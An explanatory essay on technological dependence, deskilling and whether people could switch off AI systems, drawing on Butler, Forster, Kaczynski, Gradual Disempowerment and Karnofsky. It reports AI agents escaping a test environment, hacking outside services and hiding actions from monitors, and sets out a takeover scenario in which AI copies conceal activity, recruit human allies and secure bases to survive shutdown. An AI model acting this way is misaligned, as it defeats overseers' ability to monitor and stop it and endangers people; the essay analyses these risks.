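# Technological dependence and what happens when machine help is removed

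## What dependence on machines means, and how machine help can disappear

Technological dependence means that people and institutions rely on machines for work they could not do as well, or at all, by themselves. The machine may be a pocket calculator, an aircraft's autopilot, the control software of a power station or an artificial intelligence (AI) model that writes code. Older machines mostly took over one task each, while AI models take over many, including writing and protecting the software that other machines run on.

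Machine help can end when a system breaks down, a supplier withdraws it, an attacker disables it, or the people in charge switch it off because it has become dangerous. Writers on AI disagree about what would happen next. Some think that dependence makes the off switch useless in practice, since nobody could bear the consequences of using it. Others fear that people without machines could not defend themselves against an enemy that still had them. More hopeful writers argue that machines also depend on people, for electricity and repairs among other things, and that people would recover. Still others think that only machines will be quick enough to hold off other machines, so giving them up would not protect people.

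### Use, dependence and deskilling

A machine aid is any automated system, AI included, that does part of a task a person would otherwise do. Removal is the loss of that aid, whatever the cause. Three measurements of performance on the same task separate some ideas that everyday speech runs together:

- U0 is unaided performance before adoption: how well people did the task before they had the aid.
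- A is aided performance: how well they do it with the aid.
- U1 is unaided performance after adoption: how well they do it once they have grown used to the aid and then lose it.

U0 is people's performance before they start using an aid, A is their performance with it, and U1 is their performance without it on the day it is removed. Dependence is A − U1, the drop in performance on that day. Deskilling is U0 − U1, the ability people have lost through using the aid.

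An example with invented numbers shows how much deskilling and dependence can differ. A hospital pharmacist checks 40 prescriptions an hour for dangerous combinations of drugs. The hospital buys software that does most of the checking, and she now clears 200 an hour. Some years later the software fails, and she goes back to the reference books and to 40 an hour. Her deskilling is 40 − 40 = 0, but her dependence is 200 − 40 = 160 prescriptions an hour, a shortfall that leaves the hospital in serious trouble.

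A line of algebra explains why:

A − U1 = (A − U0) + (U0 − U1)

Dependence is the gain from the aid plus the deskilling, so a very useful machine creates a large dependence even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose the pharmacist had grown rusty and managed only 25 an hour without the software. Dependence would be 175, of which 160 would come from the software's usefulness and 15 from lost skill. Refresher courses could restore the 15, but the hospital would need more pharmacists, a second system or fewer patients to make up for the other 160.

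The subtraction doesn't account for whether the work has to be done. A gap of 160 crossword clues an hour would trouble no one, so the word "dependence" should apply only to tasks people cannot leave undone. The amount of work that has to be done can also change after adoption. Before the software, the hospital took on as many patients as a pharmacist working at 40 an hour could serve. With it, the hospital may have opened new clinics that need 180 an hour, so U0 would no longer be enough.

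An institution can also lose ability while every person in it keeps theirs. If the hospital had five pharmacists before it bought the software and kept only two, its unaided performance falls from 200 an hour to 80 when the software is removed, though both remaining pharmacists are as skilled as before. An opinion piece on the news site Common Dreams describes this kind of loss at an imagined water treatment plant controlled by an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself). It argues that going back will be difficult or impossible once the human experts have gone. "Impossible" seems too strong, since hiring and training might solve the problem in time. The date of the measurement matters here, because U1 may be very different in the first hour after removal than after three months of practice.

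Much of the writing on AI risk treats lost skill and dependence as one process. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) use "enfeeblement" for what happens as people come to depend on AI for cognitive tasks they used to perform themselves. They class it as a systemic risk, one that arises from how AI becomes part of an economy and a society and doesn't require any single system to behave badly. In their account, overdependence leads to enfeeblement. The pharmacist's case shows that overdependence can occur without enfeeblement, so evidence for one is not enough to establish the other.

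### How much work people have handed over

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Both claims are the companies' own reports about products they sell.

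The numbers are smaller outside the laboratories. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms telling the US Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, on the same survey question. These figures are also self-reported, but the Census Bureau does not sell AI models. The survey counts a firm as a user whether it uses AI for all its accounting or only to word a few emails.

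The Common Dreams piece cites an Ernst & Young survey of executives in which 85% of organisations using AI agents said that at least some of those agents had acted without real-time human involvement. Of the same organisations, 26% said they could not detect unauthorised agents operating internally. Those firms would have trouble listing what they would lose if their agents were removed.

All of these figures measure use, not U1. If an engineer at Anthropic lets Claude write four-fifths of the code, we cannot tell from a count of merged lines whether the engineer could still write all of it at a slower pace.

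### How the aid disappears

The most familiar way to lose machine help is a technical outage. The Common Dreams piece cites recent outages in air travel and in Microsoft's services. It says that nobody blames AI for them directly, but attributes them to businesses and governments rushing to patch weaknesses that new AI models have found in old code that almost nobody can still read. The piece gives no dates and no evidence for this explanation.

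Suppliers can also withdraw machine help deliberately, usually with notice. The best-known case of 2026 concerns Cursor, a tool for writing software with the help of AI models from several companies. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI announced that it meant to stop supplying its models to the tool, with a proposed cut-off of 12 November. OpenAI said that, given its experience with Musk's other companies, it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It also said that the eleven weeks' notice was the longest its contract provided, and that it would not supply any future models in the meantime.

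The cut-off never happened, because OpenAI extended access on 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). The tool, by then renamed Grok Build, now offers more of OpenAI's models than before, including the flagship GPT-6 Astra. The deal also strengthens protections on how OpenAI's models and their outputs may be used, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (The Standard, 2026).

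Even a completed cut-off would probably have done little harm, because Cursor's customers did not depend heavily on OpenAI's models, though they may well depend heavily on AI models in general. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of the tool's user traffic at about 5%. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, or reached them through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) adds that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. In the terms above, A would have barely changed, because one machine aid would have replaced another.

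Other suppliers have carried out their threats. AI Central's *Access Revoked* describes how Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Two months later, Anthropic cut off OpenAI after finding that OpenAI's staff had used Claude for internal comparisons before a major launch. Anthropic based both decisions on commercial terms that forbid customers from using its models to build competing AI systems.

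The retirement of old models is far more routine. OpenAI shut down o3-mini and o4-mini on 23 October 2026, and gave six months' notice that GPT-5 and o3 would follow on 11 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that requests are not rerouted automatically, so any program that still calls the old model gets an error. Versions that customers have trained further for their own purposes stop working on the same day. Changing the model name is enough to fix most programs, though the replacement can cost more, up to four times as much per unit of input for users of GPT-5 mini. A firm can protect itself from such withdrawals by using an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone with the hardware can run it, but the firm then has to keep the hardware running.

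A developer may also stop its own systems because it no longer trusts its control over them, as OpenAI has done more than once. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused some aspects of training for two weeks (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, August 2026).

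The longer list of stoppages followed an incident on 20 September. OpenAI had given an agent in training a search task in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, but the agent got around the restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it had confirmed a repair and done further adversarial testing. Inference means running a model that is already trained, and tool use means letting it search, execute code or operate other software. In its 25 September announcement, OpenAI did not specify which other models the pause covered, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026).

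That pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI restarted training and internal inference, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October. As far as the statement shows, the people who went without machine help were OpenAI's own researchers, weeks after the company had announced its automated research intern. The eleven days without the tools would have been a fair chance to measure U1, if anyone collected the data.

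An automatic safety switch failed to end the September run, and staff shut it down by hand two and a half hours after the alert. This was a manual fallback, a prepared or improvised way for people to do a job when automation fails. It worked, but slowly. The pause removed some machine aids, but OpenAI ended it with the help of others. To find out whether it was safe to resume, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found software flaws it had not known about.

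A model can also be available and working but refuse a request, as defenders at Hugging Face found during the July attack.

In an attack, an enemy disables the aid or leaves it untrustworthy. The danger is greater when many services share a component. During its testing, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool inside widely used web software, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the root cause since February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but that no new version had been released at the time. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. Having three suppliers gives a company little protection if all three run the same faulty component.

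The remaining kind is deliberate emergency shutdown, in which a government or an operator turns off systems that other people rely on, because leaving them on looks worse. It differs from OpenAI's pauses in who bears the burden.

### When the machine is the danger

Most of the cases so far involve the loss of machine help. The harder cases involve a machine adversary, an AI system that acts against people's interests, whether under someone's direction or after escaping control. Loss of control means AI systems operate outside human control in ways their developers and users did not intend. Gradual disempowerment means a slow loss of human influence as economies, states and cultures stop needing human participation.

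The September incident was a small, brief loss of control. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and people could still act on it. That is only partly reassuring, because in October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, disclosed that they had found a way for agents inside OpenAI to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, and that they had not verified the repairs. Gradual disempowerment triggers no such alert. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule, and each step may look like the hospital's purchase of good software.

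Whether people could still shut the machines down depends first on how far performance would fall without them (A − U1) in the services that keep people alive, and on how long the drop would last. People who expect unaided performance to recover within weeks will see a shutdown as a hardship, while those who expect the experts, spare parts and paper records to be gone will see it as a catastrophe in itself and doubt that any government would order it.

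When there is an adversary, the effect of a shutdown depends on whose machines it stops. If it also stops the hostile system, people face only their own U1. If it stops the defenders' machines and leaves the attacker's running, they face an opponent at full strength. A main dispute between those who expect recovery and those who expect defeat is how long such an opponent could last without human workers to supply its power and replace its chips.

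Another option is never to switch the machines off, and to trust some of them to restrain the rest. OpenAI's plans already include this: "We expect models to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models." The company says this is how safeguards can keep pace with what the models can do. It would also make defence another task with a large A and an unknown U1, and the defending models might share weaknesses with the models they guard against.

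## The view that dependence takes away the off switch

Writers were warning as early as the age of steam engines that it might be too late to switch the machines off. On 13 June 1863 the Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed Cellarius. The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who greatly admired Charles Darwin and later became a novelist. His letter already contains much of the argument that dependence leaves people unable to turn their machines off.

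### Butler and the Erewhonians

Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life that people breed by keeping the useful designs, and he thought machines would in time become the superior race. He expected this to happen without a rebellion. People would end up like horses or dogs, well looked after because machines would still need someone to fuel them, repair them and build the next generation. People and machines would depend on each other. If all the animals in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, he wrote, the loss of human life would be fearful, and machines would do no better without people.

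He proposed destroying every machine at once and returning to the primeval condition of the race. If that was impossible, he argued, "the mischief is already done" and people were already slaves. This argument is too broad. Britain in 1863 could not have destroyed its ploughs without a famine, but nobody would say that ploughs governed Britain. People who cannot do without a machine have lost one means of controlling it, the option of getting rid of it. They may still be able to redesign it, limit its use or replace it piece by piece.

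Nine years later Butler, in *Erewhon*, moved the argument to an imaginary country whose people had acted on it. About four centuries before the narrator arrives, a professor there wrote a treatise to prove that machines would supplant the human race. Three chapters of the novel, "The Book of the Machines", give the narrator's translation. The professor imagines all machines vanishing at once, along with knives, levers, clothes, machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics. He says humanity would be extinct in six weeks, except for a few wretches who might linger but would sink below the level of monkeys within a year or two. He therefore gives up on total destruction and asks his countrymen to destroy only the machines they can spare.

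The thought experiment is harsher than any real shutdown, because it also removes the means of recovery. It is as if the pharmacist had lost her reference books and her training along with her software. The figure of six weeks therefore does not apply to people who lost their machines but kept their knowledge, their hand tools and one another. The professor's other arguments are better. He admits that a rebellion would cause "infinite suffering", but thinks it will be worse the longer people wait. He also explains why nobody stops voluntarily. Machines cannot compete with one another for survival, so people compete on their behalf, and anyone who fails to adopt the best machines falls behind.

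The Erewhonians took his advice. They destroyed every machine that had not been in use for more than 271 years and outlawed all further invention. They settled on that limit after years of arguing over a mangle popular with washerwomen, which it just excluded. Civil wars followed and nearly ruined the country. Yet the narrator finds a healthy people and well-tended fields, along with a ruined railway station. Butler's novel therefore counts against his letter, because it shows a dependent society switching its machines off and surviving, despite dreadful losses.

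It is unclear how much of this Butler believed. In the preface to the second edition he denied that he was laughing at Darwin, and hinted that the machine chapters were an example of the misuse of analogy, aimed at a book he would not name. The novel also includes a less gloomy and less famous view, from a rival Erewhonian writer who holds that machines are extra limbs. On his account a man with a spade has a longer forearm, so giving up machines would be more like losing a limb than being freed. Butler wrote in 1901 that this second view had led him to the theory in his later book *Life and Habit*.

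### A machine that nobody understands

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground, each in a separate room, and the Machine supplies their air, food, medicine and conversation. Nobody tries to turn it off, but it breaks down, and the story is interesting mainly for why they cannot mend it.

The engineers who understood the whole Machine died long ago. They left full directions, and each of their successors mastered a portion, but the better people know their own duties, the less they understand their neighbours'. The citizens have also given up their fallback, the respirators that let them visit the surface. The authorities abolish these after a young man named Kuno uses one to get out, and almost nobody minds, because few people wanted to go.

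The decline is slow enough for people to get used to it. The music develops a gasping noise, the bathwater begins to stink, and everyone complains and then forgets. Complaints go to the committee of the Mending Apparatus, which repairs the rest of the Machine, and eventually the committee admits that the Apparatus itself needs repair. In the final months the authorities ask the inhabitants of Sumatra to familiarise themselves with the central power station in France. Soon afterwards communications fail everywhere, then light and air, and people die by the hundred in the tunnels.

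In Forster's story, the door of a cell still opens when the Machine stops, because its simple hinge has no connection to the power station. Outcasts whom everyone below believed dead are living on the surface, and Kuno dies expecting them to carry on. Humanity survives the end of the Machine, which kills only the people who had arranged their lives so that they could not leave.

The story also shows a gap in the usual argument that people have reason to keep a machine running if shutting it down would be ruinous. A machine that nobody can repair will stop some day anyway, so the citizens who avoid a planned shutdown end up suffering an unplanned one.

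### The passage that Bill Joy quoted

The best-known modern statement of the argument comes from the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. Most of its readers found it through an essay in the magazine Wired by Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy had read the passage in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and was troubled to discover who had written it. He thought Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage.

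Kaczynski thought people would drift into dependence on machines. He did not claim that they would knowingly hand over power or that machines would seize it. As society grew more complex and machines more intelligent, people would let machines make more of the decisions because the results were better. Eventually the decisions that kept the system running would be too complex for people to make intelligently, and the machines would be in effective control. People would not be able to switch them off by then, because they would depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

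In this account, people can become dependent without anyone making a mistake. Each delegation improves the results, so a warning against careless delegation would not help. The argument has a weak point near the end, because people could make worse decisions than machines and still make decisions good enough to live by. The pharmacist handling 40 prescriptions an hour is far worse than her software but still much better than nothing. The passage offers no evidence on whether unaided people could keep enough food, water and power flowing, which has to be settled separately for each service. Kaczynski himself treated the drift into dependence as one of two possibilities. In the other, a small elite keeps control of the machines.

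### What makes a system hard to unplug

Officials at Britain's foreign ministry asked an AI safety researcher whether people could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. Some writers now use the word "un-unpluggability" for the properties that would prevent this. A system may gain power too quickly for people to react or too quietly for them to notice. It may run in so many places that no single switch turns it off. It may spread by copying itself, or have defences such as weapons, lawyers or a good public relations department. Dependence is another of these properties, and it requires the least capability from the system.

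According to a better-known technical argument, a system may acquire a reason to prevent its operators from switching it off, because it will often do better at its task if nobody stops it halfway. But a program that does nothing to resist removal can be just as hard to remove if enough hospitals depend on it.

Dependence makes an AI system harder to shut down in two ways. Shutting it down would damage everything built on top of it, which makes the choice less attractive even to someone with no personal stake. The damage would also fall on particular people, who will fight to keep the livelihood or comfort they stand to lose. Whether "we" can unplug the system therefore depends on who "we" includes. Decades of argument over fossil fuels suggest how hard it is to agree to give up something useful, and the dangers of burning coal are much better understood than those of AI.

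People who treat an AI system as a friend or partner may oppose its removal as fiercely as those who earn their living from it, and their opposition could arise earlier.

One scenario combines dependence with a machine adversary. People come to rely on many separate AI systems, each quite limited, until shutting them down is unthinkable, even if everyone agrees that there is a 1% chance of the systems helping to cause human extinction. A far more capable AI then emerges inside one of them and inherits this dependence. It doesn't need to plot to make people dependent, because they already are. The scenario is speculative. Its earlier steps require only ordinary commerce, but the last assumes a sudden jump in ability inside a system that people thought they understood.

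### How the cost of stopping changes the decision

A small model, with invented numbers, shows what dependence does to the decision. Let p be the probability that a system will cause serious harm if it stays on, H the size of that harm, and C the cost of doing without the system. People who weigh the two sides switch it off when

p × H > C

which means that they need a probability above C/H before they act.

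If a disaster caused by the system would do 100 units of harm and the loss from doing without the system (C) is 10, people should switch it off once the probability of disaster passes 10%. If they come to depend on it and C rises to 60, the probability must pass 60%. A 30% chance of disaster therefore justifies a shutdown in the first case but not in the second, although the machine is equally dangerous in both. Kaczynski's word "suicide" amounts to saying that C has reached 100, in which case even certain disaster would give people no reason to prefer switching the system off.

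The calculation assumes that switching off averts all the harm. If it averts only half, because copies of the system are running elsewhere, the benefit is p × 50 and both thresholds double. The first rises to 20% and the second to 120%, which is impossible for a probability. A partly effective off switch may therefore be useless to a dependent society but still quite useful to an independent one.

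Delay also matters, as the Erewhonian professor saw. Suppose people initially think a system is 5% likely to cause disaster, and would switch it off if they thought the likelihood was 10%. Each year, new evidence raises their estimate by five percentage points, but growing dependence increases the harm of doing without the system, which raises the threshold by ten. After five years they think disaster is 30% likely but need 60% to act, so the gap has grown from 5 points to 30. If their estimate rose faster than the threshold, they would eventually switch the system off. The argument therefore depends on which rises faster, and nobody has measured that.

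The breakdown in Forster's story is a reason to correct the simple sum in a different way. Suppose that a planned shutdown causes a loss of 60, as before, and that a system left running has a 50% chance of breaking down on its own, with a loss of 80 because nobody is ready. Leaving it on now carries an expected loss of 40 from breakdown, in addition to the danger of deliberate or accidental harm. With both risks included, a planned shutdown is the better choice once p passes 20%, compared with the 60% threshold from the simple sum. People who consider only the losses from a shutdown and ignore those from a breakdown will keep a fragile system running for too long.

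In the 1% scenario, anyone who rates the harm of extinction at only 100 on this scale should accept the risk to avoid a shutdown with a harm of 60. Most people would rate extinction far higher. At 10,000, a 1% risk has an expected harm of 100, which is more than 60, so shutting down is the better choice. Anyone who predicts that people would still leave the system on is then predicting that they would act against their own estimates, perhaps because the harm of a shutdown is certain and immediate, or because the people who would bear it have the most influence. Writers who say that dependence removes the off switch often don't make clear whether they mean that using it would be unwise or that people would fail to use it when they should. Making shutdowns less harmful helps with both problems, but only the second calls for giving the decision to someone else.

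Changing who decides can be enough to change the answer. A company that would lose 10 by withdrawing its product, and would bear only 5 of the 100 lost in a disaster, has no selfish reason to withdraw it, however likely the disaster is. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a developer will sometimes stop anyway, but they are weak evidence of what would happen with a system that thousands of hospitals and banks use every day.

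A tested fallback is the most direct reply to the argument because it lowers C, the harm done by switching off. If a water company has trained staff and working hand valves, the harm from losing its control software might fall from 60 to 25, and the threshold would then fall to 25%. Testing is essential because a company that believes C is 25 when it is really 60 may switch off at a 30% risk, causing 60 in harm to avert an expected 30. Operators who have never tried to run without a system may just as easily make the opposite error, expecting a catastrophe when the result would be a bad week, and leave a dangerous machine running out of fear. People can therefore partly choose the size of C, which Kaczynski's picture of a drift leaves out. The harm from a large shutdown is much harder to estimate than that from shutting down a single waterworks.

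### Institutions that no longer need people

Critics can fairly object that none of this is new, since people have long lived with institutions that they could not stop without serious harm. A majority of voters cannot quickly switch off the banking system, the road network or the international grain trade. If that is what losing control means, city dwellers lost it when they stopped growing their own food. The objection seems right as an answer to Butler's letter and largely right as an answer to Kaczynski.

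But people have rarely controlled those institutions by threatening to abolish them. They vote, strike, resign, refuse to buy, and occasionally refuse to shoot, and these methods work because the institutions need voters, workers, customers and soldiers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could remove that need. The objection is weaker against their argument than against the older ones.

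In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because of explicit controls, such as elections and consumer choice, and partly because these systems have never been able to run without people. Firms need staff and have to pay them, and the staff spend their wages on things they want. Governments need tax revenue from a productive population, and officials and soldiers who will carry out orders. Cultures need people to create and pass on ideas, so ideas that destroy the people who hold them tend not to last. AI that does these jobs better or more cheaply weakens both the need for people and the explicit controls at once, because those controls have depended on people's economic and political power.

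Competition drives the process. A firm that keeps people in the loop loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that slows its firms down falls behind its rivals. As more of a government's revenue comes from AI and less from wages, it has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can neglect their populations. Economic and political changes also reinforce each other, since companies that have grown rich on AI can press for laws that suit them, and those laws speed up the replacement of people. No single AI system has to be hostile or even disobedient for this to happen. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be a permanent loss of human influence that amounts to an existential catastrophe.

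Butler thought that the machines would treat people kindly because they needed them. Forster's Kuno drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise, saying of the Machine that "if it could work without us, it would let us die". *Gradual Disempowerment* gives Kuno's remark an economic mechanism and explains how people could lose the off switch without anyone taking it from them. Stopping a system requires someone to give the order and others to obey it. If officials rely on AI for their advice and revenue, and AI also carries out their orders, citizens may agree that a system should stop but have no way to stop it. Similarly, a dockers' strike works because ships are waiting to be unloaded, and it loses its force once the cranes can unload them without dockers.

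A state may keep serving people it does not need, which weakens the argument. States spend heavily on the very old and the severely disabled, whom they do not need for labour or for war. This is partly because these people vote and have relatives who work, which fits the theory, but law, habit and moral conviction also contribute and fit it less well. The example of oil does not fully support the theory either. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a well-run democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. If so, the institutions people build before AI takes over most work may matter a good deal. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norwegians still do nearly all of Norway's work, and that no society has yet tested what happens when people contribute almost nothing. Both points are true, but the lack of a test also means that their conclusion rests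 on extrapolation.

The philosopher Adam Bales raises a more general difficulty in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). He separates the claim that AI systems become powerful from the claim that people become powerless, and asks what else would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. One side can gain power without the other losing it. A surgeon has great power over an unconscious patient, who may wake up with more control over her own life than she had before. Bales's distinction does not show that people would keep their influence, but it does mean that anyone who claims they have lost it must do more than list the things AI runs. They must also show that people no longer have a say in how AI runs those things. Kulveit and colleagues at least offer a mechanism for this loss, while Kaczynski appealed only to complexity.

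### Evidence from conversations with AI

Direct evidence of people giving up their judgement to AI is scarce. The largest study so far is *Who's in Charge?* by Sharma, McCain, Douglas and colleagues, published in January 2026. Two of its four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers used an automated, privacy-protecting method to classify about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for exchanges that might distort users' picture of reality, push them into value judgements that were not really their own, or lead them to act against their values.

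Severe cases were rare. Serious potential for distorting someone's view of reality appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300, for distorting value judgements in one in 2,100, and for distorting actions in one in 6,000. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Some users had Claude write entire messages to partners or relatives and apparently sent them unchanged. Signs of severe reliance, such as users seeming unable to get through the day without the model, appeared in about one conversation in 2,500. The researchers also found that the potential for disempowerment grew over time, and that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of it.

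The ratings are the most worrying result, because they fit a pattern of drift in which each step pleases the person who takes it. The rates are harder to interpret. They count conversations, not people, so a few heavy users could account for many of the cases. Even a tiny rate still means many conversations, because the total is very large. The classifier measured the potential for harm in a transcript, but it could not observe what users did afterwards or whether they would have judged better alone.

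None of this is much evidence about whether a society could switch its machines off. The hospital pharmacist might never confide in a chatbot, but her hospital would still be in trouble without its software. A sample of consumer conversations does not include automated checks of that kind. Conversely, a million people could let a model write all their apologies, and the water supply would still work if the model went offline. Adding up individual habits does not measure the dangerous kind of dependence, which lies in staffing levels, supply contracts and missing fallbacks. Evidence that people lose skills by using machines is more relevant, but it too is mostly about individuals.

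The study does bear on one part of the argument, the prediction that people will resist losing a machine they are attached to. OpenAI had already met such resistance in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a newer model. Users protested, many of them writing as if someone had died, and their protests led the company to restore the old model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT six months later, in February 2026, despite further protests.

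## The view that people without machines could not defend themselves

The argument about the off switch mostly concerns the harm people would do to themselves by using it. Another worry is that people might lose their machines while an opponent keeps its own. Some writers think people would be defeated in a conflict like that, even if the machines on the other side were no cleverer than humans.

The best-known case for this view is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. By "defeat" he means everyone being killed, enslaved or forcibly contained.

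### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Karnofsky argues that if people keep building AI systems with human-like abilities to plan and do research, those systems could overthrow humanity if they worked together to do it. He sets aside the question of why they would. He thinks anyone who accepts this argument should already be worried, because very few things could end civilisation even if someone tried to use them to do so.

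Earlier versions of the argument relied on superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined one that could invent weapons and foresee every countermeasure. Karnofsky agrees that such a system would be dangerous, but he thinks the argument works without it. He imagines a great many AI attackers, each with roughly the abilities of a well-paid person who works from home, such as a software engineer or a financial trader. He compares them to a hostile population on another planet, about as large as ours and growing fast, that attacks us using only the internet.

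The population of AI copies could grow quickly, because some would earn money to rent hardware for more copies while others worked out how to run on less hardware. Karnofsky thinks they might reach billions and have their own economy at least as big as the human one.

People could try to unplug the servers, which he admits would make things harder for the machines. But he expects people will by then have put AI to work throughout the economy, perhaps including robots and weapons. Hostile systems would mostly behave well while they were weak, much as a discontented population puts up with its government until a revolt could succeed. To survive a shutdown, they would need somewhere safe to run. Human allies, won over by money, promises or threats, could rent property and servers in their own names. Or the systems could stay on a company's own servers and make their activity look like ordinary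 work. Once such a base was strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

He also does not think that building only a few such systems would be much safer. An escaped copy would then have plenty of computing power available to use and little competition from other AIs. He borrows Carl Shulman's description of this world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

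The attackers in Karnofsky's scenario could include most of the AI systems that people were relying on for help. People would then have to defend themselves against those systems without their help, so their performance would fall from A to U1 just as the task became much harder.

The weakest part of the argument is Karnofsky's assumption that the AIs would coordinate. Readers of his essay asked why systems with different goals would cooperate, when even a small difference between two powerful systems might set them against each other and give people time to react. He replied that the essay was only about what would happen if AIs attacked together, but that shared goals seemed reasonably likely among systems developed in very similar ways. Another reader doubted the comparison with revolutions. In a civil war some people expect to gain from either side's victory, but almost everyone would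 lose from an AI takeover, so people would have an unusually strong reason to unite. That seems right, though governments have often failed to act together on dangers that threatened them all.

### How many copies could run

Karnofsky's estimate of the number of attackers starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. A developer that has just finished training therefore has access to enough hardware for a great many copies. He took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who had estimated how much computing power human-level AI might need by comparison with the brain. The calculation goes as follows:

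1. Training the first human-level system, which he supposes will happen around 2036, takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second.
3. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million.
5. Instead of one copy for 300 million years, the same computing power could run 300 million copies for one year each.

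This is about 6% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at five billion, and more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves.

The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computing power used to train the AI to the computing power needed to run each copy. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Raising that figure to 10¹⁵ operations a second, with nothing else changed, would reduce the number of copies to about 32 million. He says that using all of her central estimates would strengthen his point, since they also put human-level AI later, when developers would have more computing power.

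A developer that had spent its whole budget on training could not also afford to run 300 million copies. Karnofsky argues that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay the same amount again once it had worked. Falling prices would soon let other developers afford both the training and the copies too.

Published estimates for the largest training runs of 2025 were around 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about two thousand times smaller than the run Karnofsky imagined. If 10²⁷ operations were enough to train a human-level system, the same division would give about 317,000 copies running for a year, which is the workforce of a large company. If such systems arrived early, there would therefore be fewer copies at first, as Karnofsky recognised.

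The date of 2036, which he considered fairly early, seems less bold than it did in 2022. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long human experts would need. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, by AISI's February 2026 estimate, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that two newer models had already beaten the trend. AISI warns that the trend cannot be used to predict when AI will reach a particular level of ability. It adds that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. It is therefore misleading to count each copy of a model as one worker, and 300 million copies of one model would all struggle with the same tasks.

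The computing power needed to run a copy is no longer fixed either, because newer models do better when they use more of it on a problem. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that multiplying the computing budget by a given factor added a similar amount of progress each time, with no sign of levelling off. Whoever controls the hardware therefore has to choose between many weaker copies and fewer strong ones. Karnofsky allowed for this choice in a footnote, but readers who see his headline number can easily forget it.

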